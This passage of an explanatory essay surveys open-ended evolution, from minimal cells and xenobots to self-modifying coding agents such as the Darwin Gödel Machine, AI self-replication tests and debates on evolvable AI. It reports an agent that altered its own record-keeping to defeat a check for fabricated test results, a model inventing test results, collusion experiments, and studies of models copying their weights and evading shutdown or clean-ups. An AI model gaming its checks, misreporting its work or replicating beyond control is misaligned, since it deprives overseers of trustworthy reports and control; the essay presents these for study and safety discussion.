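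Cells carrying one segment of the second design at first formed only a tiny colony, but after some days faster-growing patches appeared in it. The cells in these patches had mutations near an essential gene that compensated for a mistake in the design. The researchers eventually found that they had deleted a promoter, a stretch of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, and they restored it in later versions.

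### Two thousand generations of recovery

In *Evolution of a minimal cell* (2023), Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues tested how well such a cell can evolve. They used JCVI-syn3B, a version with 493 genes, including 19 that researchers had put back to make it easier to work with. They kept four populations of it and, for comparison, four of syn1.0, and moved 1% of every population to fresh medium each day. A population needs log₂ 101, or about 6.66, doublings to regain its size after each transfer, so 300 days amounts to 1,997 generations.

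Both strains had plenty of mutations. They acquired about three per hundred million DNA letters per generation, the highest rate recorded for any cellular organism. Each population had more than ten million cells, so every letter of the genome would have mutated over 250 times during the experiment.

To measure fitness, the team grew each strain for a day in competition with a fluorescent version of syn1.0. If N₀ and N are the numbers of the tested strain at the start and end, and R₀ and R are those of the fluorescent one, the fitness is

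W = ln(N / N₀) / ln(R / R₀)

A strain that multiplies fourfold while its competitor multiplies sixteenfold has a fitness of ln 4 / ln 16 = 0.5. The researchers scaled the results so that the original syn1.0 had a fitness of 1. The minimal cell started 53% lower, at about 0.47, and averaged 0.998 after 2,000 generations.

By this measure the minimal cell caught up with the original syn1.0, but the syn1.0 populations had also improved in the meantime. The recovery looks less complete in the team's other measure, maximum growth rate. The minimal cell started 57% lower, and Moger-Reischer and colleagues report gains of 17% to 68% across the two strains. Even a 68% gain would bring it only from 43% to about 72% of the original rate. The two measures can differ because the result of a day of competition also depends on how soon cells start growing and how they cope when food runs short.

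Selection seems to have acted on 14 genes in the minimal cell and 16 in syn1.0. The two strains acquired mutations in different sets of the essential genes they shared. A quarter of the minimal cell's 14 genes code for proteins of unknown function, so evolution could improve parts that no engineer would have known how to improve.

One gene on both lists was *ftsZ*, which affects how cells divide and what shape they take. It was among the 19 that researchers had put back, and mutations that cut its protein short appeared in several populations. Introducing one of these mutations into the ancestors raised fitness by 14% in the minimal cell and 25% in syn1.0, but it made minimal cells 19% narrower and syn1.0 cells 25% wider. Over the whole experiment, syn1.0 cells became 85% wider, while the minimal cells stayed about the same. Moger-Reischer and colleagues suggest that the minimal cell may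 be unable to take in enough material to grow larger, since it has lost more than half of its membrane-transport proteins.

The full recovery may also depend on the rich medium. *Adaptive laboratory evolution of a genome-reduced Escherichia coli* (2019) notes that *E. coli* strains with reduced genomes mostly grow normally on a rich medium but often grow slowly on a poorer one.

### Evolving a shape, then building it

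In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues evolved bodies in simulated physics, as Sims had, but they intended to build theirs. Their creatures are widely known as xenobots, after the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In the simulation, each body was made of small blocks of passive skin or contracting heart muscle. The algorithm scored each body by how far it moved in ten seconds. The team ran it 100 times from different random populations to get a variety of good designs.

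Their first designs could not work in reality. The team had simulated dry land and let evolution set the timing of every muscle block, and the winning designs bounded along, completely off the ground 47% of the time. Real xenobots sink in water and always keep part of their underside on the dish. Researchers call this kind of mismatch the reality gap.

The team responded by simulating water and giving each muscle block a random timing that mutation could not change. A lineage could then improve only through its shape and the placement of its muscle. The new designs touched the ground 93% of the time. The researchers also disturbed the timing of the best designs and preferred those that still moved well. They rejected designs that were more than half muscle or had gaps too narrow to stay open in living tissue. They shaped the chosen designs by hand from frog cells.

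To test whether the shape caused the movement, the researchers built six copies of one design and recorded 27 runs. The copies moved in the direction that the simulation predicted. When the researchers turned them upside down, they covered much less distance, as the simulated body did. This is good evidence for one design, but the match was in direction and the effect of inversion, and the paper doesn't claim that every design transfers from simulation to living tissue. Frog skin normally grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that would have propelled the xenobots. The simulation left cilia out, so the team suppressed them in the real bodies to match.

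The living cells also did things that the algorithm had not rewarded, using abilities they already had as frog cells. The heart cells synchronised their contractions, although the simulation had treated their timing as random. The bodies closed their own wounds, and groups of bodies pushed debris into piles.

### Copies made from loose cells

The debris piles led to another experiment, in which Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues replaced the debris with loose frog stem cells (*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, 2021). The parents were spheres of about 3,000 cells, which form without sculpting and swim with their cilia. Twelve parents moved among about 60,000 loose cells and pushed some of them into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells stuck together and developed into swimming spheres over five days. No offspring formed in dishes without parents. For each further round,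 the researchers moved the offspring to a new dish and supplied fresh cells.

The offspring got smaller and fewer with each round until they could no longer swim. To make replication last longer, the team again used an evolutionary algorithm, this time to vary the parents' shape. It scored each shape in simulation by

f = g + s / p

where g is the number of generations produced, s is the size of the largest pile at the end, and p is the size that a pile needs to become an offspring. A shape that produced two generations and then a pile half the necessary size would score 2.5. The fraction rewarded progress towards the next generation.

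The best shape the team could build was a C with a narrow mouth, which scooped up loose cells. In the University of Vermont's *Team builds first living robots*, Kriegman says no human engineer would have come up with the shape.

| Shape of first parents | Rounds in each trial | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| C-shape | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

The C-shaped trial with two rounds ended early because of a fungal infection. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.019), but it is based on only eight trials.

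C-shaped parents produce spherical offspring, so a better shape is not inherited and natural selection cannot build on it. Kriegman and colleagues point out that nothing in the xenobots clearly corresponds to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller or description. The xenobots are also made of the kind of parts that von Neumann avoided. Each part is a living cell that can stick to others and grow cilia, so the parents only have to push the parts together.

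This also makes replication easy to stop. It ends when people stop supplying cells, and a sphere falls apart after 10 to 14 days anyway. Kriegman and colleagues still hope that replicating swarms could do useful work. In a simulation where swarms closed electric circuits by accident, the number of lights they switched on grew with the square of time, as long as the supply of cells kept growing too.

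*Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (2023) describes similar moving bodies made of cells from adult human windpipes.

### Should engineers look for novelty?

In *Open-endedness in synthetic biology* (*Science Advances*, 2024), Stock and Gorochowski argue that biological engineers should value a design's novelty at least as much as how well it meets its target. Engineers already use evolution to improve proteins, but they usually keep only the variants closest to what they want. Returns then diminish, and products that work in the laboratory often fail outside it. They compare this failure to the reality gap. They also apply Lehman and Stanley's stepping-stone argument to the search for new biological functions.

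Their proposals adapt novelty search and MAP-Elites to the laboratory. A researcher who wants a fluorescent protein of a particular colour could keep every variant with a new colour, even a dim one, and optimise the closest match later. To find a microbe that breaks down a pollutant, a researcher could keep the best one for each growth medium and each number of altered genes. A varied collection is more likely to include something that works in the real world, since its members are unlikely to share a weakness.

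The xenobot work supports this last point, because the team needed many designs to find one that passed its filters. But the main evidence for novelty search comes from simulations, where trying another candidate takes little effort. Novelty search's success in mazes also depended on how the experimenters described behaviour, and a microbe's behaviour may be harder to describe usefully. As a biological example, Stock and Gorochowski cite a long experiment in which *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate within 40,000 generations, though nobody was selecting for it.

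The opposing argument is that a design must be predictable to be safe to use. *Synthetic biology industry* (2019) says a driving aim of the field is to make biology "easier to engineer and more predictive". Stock and Gorochowski accept that evolved designs are harder to predict and control. They cite advice to use evolution only while designing a product, then limit the product's capacity to evolve further. They also expect containment or built-in kill switches to be necessary. They recommend learning from AI safety research, because what an engineer wants, what the experiment rewards and what helps an organism reproduce can all differ.

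The minimal cell was designed, but its designers could not predict from published knowledge whether it would live. Repeated testing can make up for this lack of understanding only if the organism stays the same, and syn3B changed substantially in 300 days. At its mutation rate, a kill switch that a single mutation could disable would soon fail in at least one cell of a large population, and if the switch slowed growth, that cell's descendants would spread. Confining evolution to the design phase is therefore much easier for a purified protein, or for xenobots that cannot pass on their shape, than for a microbe that reproduces by itself.

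### Cells from non-living parts

Syn3.0 had a synthetic genome, but the researchers had to put it into an existing bacterial cell. Other groups are trying to build the whole cell from chemicals. By 2025 they had copied DNA inside artificial cells and made membranes that could divide. According to Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive. But they're a step toward the first synthetic life* (2026), nobody had linked the two so that DNA controlled growth and division.

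In July 2026 Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams announced that they had done so. The University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle could revolutionize biological engineering* (2026) says they assembled the cell, called SpudCell, entirely from non-living components. Eisberg (2026), in *SpudCell*, gives its genome as 90,000 base pairs, about a sixth of syn3.0's, and says it can feed, grow, copy its genome and carry out genetically encoded division. Zimmer and Hernandez (2026), in The New York Times, report that the cells also compete with each other for food. Live Science's *Scientists just created the most lifelike cell ever made in a lab* notes that the work appeared as a preprint that other scientists had not yet formally reviewed.

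Adamala does not believe that SpudCell is alive. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* calls it a bag of molecules that started to behave like life, and reports that it cannot survive without constant deliveries of food and ribosomes. Ribosomes make proteins by following genetic instructions, so they fill much of the role of von Neumann's constructor. SpudCell can copy its description, but people have to supply the ribosomes that carry it out. Adamala and others have founded a research coalition called Biotic to turn SpudCells into independent cells. One of its members told Science News that they are still "quite far from a working synthetic cell".

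## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent is a program that gives a programming task to a language model, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the results to it, repeating this until the task is finished. The agent's own code, which contains its tools, prompts and working routine, is ordinary text, so the agent can edit it like any other program. But the agent cannot change the language model, which it depends on an AI company to supply, as SpudCell depends on people for its ribosomes.

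*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the DGM, that applies a form of evolution to such agents. The DGM starts with one agent, then repeatedly has agents produce modified versions of themselves and tests these versions on programming tasks.

### Tests instead of proofs

The name combines Darwin with the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber argues in *Goedel Machines* that it would not switch to a goal with easy rewards unless it first proved the switch useful by the standard of its present goal. The machine also has to ignore a real improvement if no proof can show that it is useful.

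Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice. Whether a new tool helps an agent, for example, depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. They therefore test each change instead, which lets them try changes that nobody could prove useful. But a test provides evidence only about the tasks it contains, so they lose Schmidhuber's guarantee.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

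The first agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The main tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects. The system generated 80 new agents as follows:

1. It picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the original agent.
2. It gives another language model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. The model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
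3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

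w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The second solves 40% and has no children, so its weight is 0.27. The third solves 20%, also has no children, and has a weight of 0.05. The system picks the first agent about 24% of the time, the second 65% and the third 11%. The formula favours good agents with few working children, but weak agents can still be picked.

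### What improved, and why

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages of a file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A system that kept only improvements would have missed that agent, as it would have missed some of Avida's routes to EQU.

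Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

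The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad modification held back every later agent. Self-modification mattered less, since about 60% of the gain on each benchmark remained when the original agent did all the modifying. However, the agents seem to have become better at modifying code. In the full system, 51.3% of the new SWE-bench agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made the changes.

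The comparison is slightly uneven because the versions ran for the same number of iterations but at different costs. One full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. Three full runs on Polyglot, which is much cheaper to run, gave similar results, averaging 40.7%.

Scores from the search itself also tend to overstate the best agent's ability. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both. A drop like the best agent's is likely whenever a system picks the best of many agents by their results on a few tasks.

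OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of the DGM's gain, because its first and last agents used the same language model. But the faulty tests make it harder to interpret a score of 50%.

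The improvements carried over to some other models but not all. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second is weak evidence.

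### Designed mutations

The DGM combines evolution and design. A model examines why an agent failed and proposes a remedy, as an engineer would. Selection works much as it does in any evolutionary algorithm, since agents with higher scores tend to leave more children. People defined the score, so the process is closer to breeding than to natural selection.

The DGM's agents are written in ordinary Python, which is as brittle as the machine code that Ray avoided in Tierra, but the language model can usually propose changes that make sense. About half the children lost the ability to edit code, so testing was still necessary.

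Other systems, of which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best known, combine language models and selection without having the program rewrite itself. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits AlphaEvolve with discoveries in scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve searches for programs that solve a problem people have set, whereas a DGM agent also works on the program that makes the next improvement.

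### An arms race in Core War

POET kept giving its agents new obstacle courses. Kumar and colleagues instead gave programs new opponents in the programming game Core War. The programs, called warriors, share a memory and take turns executing instructions. Each tries to make the others crash, often by overwriting their code.

Digital Red Queen begins with one warrior. In each round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini writes and mutates warriors, and MAP-Elites keeps the best of each kind. The winner joins the list of opponents for the next round. A battle between N warriors awards N points at an even rate over time, shared at each moment among the warriors still alive. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

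In a single round, Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Between them, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but they were specialists, and each beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. Further rounds produced warriors that did better against human-written opponents they had never faced, and one beat about 80% of them.

Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how they fared against different opponents, although their code remained just as varied. The tendency was weak and showed up only across many runs, but it suggests that an arms race can settle on one good general strategy instead of producing new ones forever. Change slowed within each run partly because each new warrior faced all the earlier ones, so each addition to the list altered the contest less. Cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C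 beats A were 77% less common when warriors faced up to ten earlier winners than when they faced only the previous one.

### A world without a set task

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, does not score its agents. Twenty agents, each controlled by a copy of the same language model, live on a grid where they need food and die after at most 100 steps. They can move, talk, share or steal energy, and reproduce. Each agent has a personality, which is a list of numbers describing traits such as openness and dominance, and a child inherits its parent's list with random changes. Agents can also leave written notes that others can read and edit, and the notes remain after the agents that wrote them die.

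The notes included maps of food, plans for sharing energy, orders to report to a "command hub" and manifestos against such orders. The researchers had Claude models trace which notes had influenced later ones, and they found branching lines of descent. Each setting had five runs of up to 3,000 steps:

| Setting | Average survival of population (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.31 |
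| No motivation in the prompt | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Agents cannot see existing notes | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| The same, with plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 |

Agents told to be creative wrote so much that they neglected to eat and reproduce, and their populations soon died out. *TerraLingua* concludes that the standard setting gave the best balance of survival and output. But populations lasted longest when no agent could read the notes, so there is little sign that this written culture helped agents survive. *TerraLingua* suggests that agents who couldn't read the notes did better because they had less to process.

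It is also unclear how much of the culture evolved. Before the simulation began, the language model had already learned from human writing, which includes plenty of manifestos and committee plans. In von Neumann's terms, the parts were already very capable. The model never changed during a run, and people wrote the rules for mutating personalities.

### Evolving the improver

The DGM's agents could change their own code but not the step in which o1 proposed improvements. That step used instructions that people had written for programming tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs a task and another that modifies the whole program, including itself.

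They tried it on two tasks besides programming. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, they wrote reward functions for training a four-legged robot. The system evolved agents on rewards for walking, then tested them on rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. These are the median test scores from five runs:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
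|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed modifier | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The original agent scored zero on papers because it gave answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. Hyperagents did about as well as the DGM that people had adapted by hand, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The result is still useful because people no longer had to do the adapting.

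Hyperagents also developed general methods, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance. Modifiers that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots later improved agents that graded solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The original modifier had made almost no progress on the grading task in 50 iterations. This is better evidence of learning to improve than the DGM provided.

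*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems like this "fully open-ended". *Hyperagents* makes more modest claims and says that its results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Those results come from fixed tasks and unchanging language models, with a fixed way of choosing parents in the main experiments.

A different successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this is because an agent that scores well may produce poor children. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of the descendants' success would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that success from the descendants it has already tested.

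None of these systems trains a new language model. AI companies also use coding agents to help train language models, but people set the goals and decide what to keep. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind that figure.

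### An agent that disabled its check

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM to correct a fault in the agents. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes produced made-up results for tests it had not run. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this.

One agent earned 1.67 with real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by changing its own record-keeping so that the check could no longer detect made-up results. This left the fault unfixed and violated its instructions not to alter the markers involved. The researchers had hidden the check's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

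The GenProg candidate that deleted its target files had also interfered with its own test. The DGM can more easily arrive at such interference by chance, because it modifies the agent's code and part of the evidence came from that code. The researchers found the cheat by reading the modifications. They also inspected the agents' code and logs in the main programming experiments, and report finding no cheats there.

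### Experience that outweighs training

An agent may also change its behaviour without changing its code. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave language models a growing record of their earlier choices and rewards. They call this self-evolution, but it involves no rewriting and no selection among variants.

In one experiment, models could attempt mathematics problems with a programming tool, losing 0.7 points, or by reasoning alone, losing 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. A model that can solve an easy problem either way therefore scores 1 point by reasoning alone and 0.5 with the tool. On a hard problem, the tool gives a higher expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

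Han and colleagues trained a version of the Qwen3-4B model to use the tool. It used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems at first, but on only 17.2% after a record of five easy ones, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. It had learned a habit that suited only the easy problems. This is a failure of judgement more than a departure from human values, so the word "alignment" makes it sound more alarming than it is.

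In another experiment, eight agents chose whether to collude, which paid off only if enough of them did. Training against collusion reduced it at first. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged others and collusion rose again over three rounds, but when six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged it. In a bargaining experiment, trained agents kept to their assigned roles fairly consistently, while untrained ones increasingly abandoned them. The effects of training therefore did not always wear off, and what the environment rewarded made a large difference.

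### Control against creativity

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that control and creativity are in tension. People use open-ended search to find things they could not have foreseen, so its results are hard to predict. Tighter limits make the results easier to control but may exclude useful surprises. Sheth and colleagues argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) for dealing with these problems before people deploy such systems.

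So far, most of the DGM's changes have been ones a programmer might make, and Zhang and colleagues report no malicious behaviour. This is only mildly reassuring, because their agents relied on language models from 2024 and early 2025, had a narrow task, and went through at most 150 iterations. The people who looked for problems had also built the system.

They used or suggested several safeguards, each with a limit:

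| Safeguard | Limit |
|---|---|
| Run agents in an isolated environment with time limits | Does not show how an agent will behave after people start using it elsewhere |
| Let agents edit only their own code | Hyperagents already extend this to the improvement step |
| Keep every version so that people can trace changes | People must read the changes, which gets harder as agents multiply and their code grows |
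| Hide the code of the checks | One agent defeated a hidden check |
| Include safety in the score | The agent that disabled its check was under selection for exactly this kind of score |

Isolation is probably the strongest of these while a search is running. Kumar and colleagues say that code from Digital Red Queen cannot run outside its simulator, because it uses an artificial language for an artificial machine. As with Tierra, this protection depends on how secure the simulator is. The DGM lacks this protection because its agents write ordinary Python and need to run it.

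Zhang and colleagues also suggest giving the system a part that agents cannot modify, which can evaluate and stop the rest of the system. Their experiment shows that protecting the evaluator's code would not be enough. The evaluator would also need records of the agent's actions that the agent could not change.

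## AI systems that copy themselves, and whether they could evolve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent produces a child only when the surrounding software calls for one, and people can switch that software off. Researchers have tested whether a language model could copy itself onto another computer without help. Some biologists think that if it could, populations of AI systems might evolve much as Ray's programs did in Tierra, but on ordinary computers instead of inside a virtual machine.

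A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the software that runs it, and companies start and stop copies all day. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a mathematics project in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once.

Copying is harder when no person carries out or approves the steps. The model has to find a computer, get its weights and software onto it and start the copy. Even if it can do all this, its copies would evolve only if they had heritable differences that affected how many copies they left. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* similarly argues that computers could evolve into humanity's successors only if they replicated entirely without people and kept getting better at it.

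### Tests of self-copying

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) separately tests the abilities an AI system would need to replicate itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided these into obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of where they are stored, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping the copy running for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five leading models on them. The models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly, but the researchers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

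A model can do well on each step of copying itself and still usually fail at the whole task. If copying takes ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes all ten in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). At 80% per step, that falls to about 11%. These figures assume that one failure ends the attempt, so a model that notices its mistakes and tries again would do better.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could copy themselves from start to finish. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, they gave two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, tools for operating a computer. In ten trials, Meta's model produced a working copy 50% of the time and Alibaba's 90%. With so few trials, a true rate between about 20% and 80% could produce a result of 50%. BGR objects that the researchers had told the models to copy themselves, or to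 do so if they were about to be shut down, and that the models could not have done it without the tools. In a larger Fudan study in 2025, 11 of 32 systems succeeded.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether agents could also get onto other machines. Live in the Future gives a success rate of 81% for one of Anthropic's models, but the test conditions made success easier. The target machines had a weakness that a competent administrator would have fixed, and they already had processors capable of running the model. The agents were instructed to replicate, and nobody reviewed their commands. Outside the test, an agent would also have to find suitable machines.

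Anthropic's report of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, is about smaller models on household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. When the researchers removed some of the security steps, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* says that a model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware the researchers tried.

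Anthropic forecast that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights would follow soon after. It expected such systems to spread slowly, perhaps taking days to double in number, but to be hard to shut down because they would have no central off switch. The forecast extrapolates from simplified tests, and Gulf News notes that Anthropic has not shown a fully autonomous AI spreading across real household devices.

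Most of these results show what a model can do when asked, but are little evidence of whether it would do so unasked. The AI researcher Séb Krier argues that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do. His argument is a good reason not to infer a survival instinct from the tests in which models were threatened with shutdown. It is less reassuring about the danger, because a malicious person could give a model the same instruction and get real copies.

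### What the copies could inherit

Exact copies supply no heritable variation. Ray built copying errors into Tierra, but an ordinary computer copies a file of weights with almost no errors. If a thousand identical models spread across the internet, the ones that land on good machines will leave more copies, but those copies will be no better at spreading than any others.

Two copies of a model can still behave differently, because models choose their words partly at random and because the copies encounter different situations. These differences disappear unless an agent stores them in something it passes on. In a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list several things that could carry them:

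- the prompt, or standing instructions, that an agent gives its model;
- its stored memories;
- tools and code it has written;
- adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour.

The weights themselves can also change, either through further training (fine-tuning) or when someone merges the weights of two models into one.

Suppose an agent writes itself a note on how to run in less memory, and includes the note when it copies itself. Its descendants can run on more machines, so they double every three days, while agents without the note double every four. After 36 days, one agent with the note has become 4,096 and one without it has become 512. The note has spread by natural selection, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

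| System | What varies and is passed on | What decides which versions multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of a model | Nothing | Luck |
| Self-copying agents with notes | Notes, prompts, tools | The environment |
| Models that people modify and share | Weights, adapters | People who choose what to reuse |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Test scores set by people |
| Tierra | Program code | Competition for memory and processor time |

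The second row is the worrying one, and none of the replication tests above was designed to measure it. The missing piece is fairly ordinary, though, since many agents already keep notes and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents already inherit changes to their code.

Rana and Singh propose that regulators check AI systems for five properties: the ability to create new instances without people, heritable information, ways of varying that information, selection pressure, and access to an outside environment. These criteria would identify a self-copying agent that keeps notes. But Rana and Singh count benchmarks as selection pressure, so a closely supervised breeding program would also have most of the properties. Their list is therefore more useful for choosing which systems to examine than for judging which are dangerous.

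### Hendrycks on competition between companies

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems can evolve without being able to copy themselves. Companies copy, modify and abandon AI systems under competitive pressure, and he thinks this already amounts to Darwinian selection. He expects it to give AI systems the drives typical of evolved creatures for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources.

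The philosopher Maarten Boudry observes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that most people who worry about AI seeking power rely on a different argument from Hendrycks's, called instrumental convergence. It holds that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to keep itself running because that helps with almost any goal. Hendrycks's argument doesn't require the system to work anything out. For example, one company's assistant might ask permission before every expensive step while a rival's does not. If customers prefer the rival's because it is faster, companies will copy it and develop it further, and assistants will become less supervised without anyone wanting that.

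Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems satisfy a minimal definition of natural selection. But they use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent planners direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals. If companies and their customers want obedient, non-aggressive systems, companies can select for those traits, and even ruthless competition need not produce selfish systems. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

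In the example of the two assistants, Boudry and Friederich could say that the customers acted as breeders and got the speed they selected for. But the customers also got less supervision, which they hadn't asked for. Domestication is only reassuring if the traits people select for don't bring unwanted ones with them.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry address this problem in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry helped introduce the idea of major transitions. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control. They cite Tierra as an example of how quickly an ecosystem can produce parasites and cheats.

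Müller and colleagues think that even breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for yield, and neither trait helps a cow or a maize plant escape. Companies select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because their own cognitive ability is superior. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, while selection for intelligence could make AI harder to control.

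Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate with it. People have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass grandmasters without being any harder to control. This is a fair point about motives, but being good at chess gives a program no way to copy files. Companies select coding agents for skill at operating computers, which an agent would also need to copy itself. Ordinary selection could therefore make agents better able to escape, whether or not it also makes them want to.

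Müller and colleagues also argue that any imperfect limit on reproduction will favour whatever gets around it. They compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Suppose there are a million self-copying agents, of which 100 have an inherited trait that protects them from removal. Each clean-up removes 99% of the others, and the survivors multiply until there are a million again.

| Clean-ups so far | Share of agents with the trait |
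|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 99% |

Similarly, Ofria's organisms in Avida evolved to replicate slowly only during his test. But a clean-up can favour resistant agents only if some agents inherit resistance. If the agents are all exact copies of a single model, the 1% left after removing 99% are no more resistant than the rest, so the next attempt should work as well as the last. An imperfect limit can also be worth having even when it breeds resistance, as antibiotics have been.

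### Inherited learning

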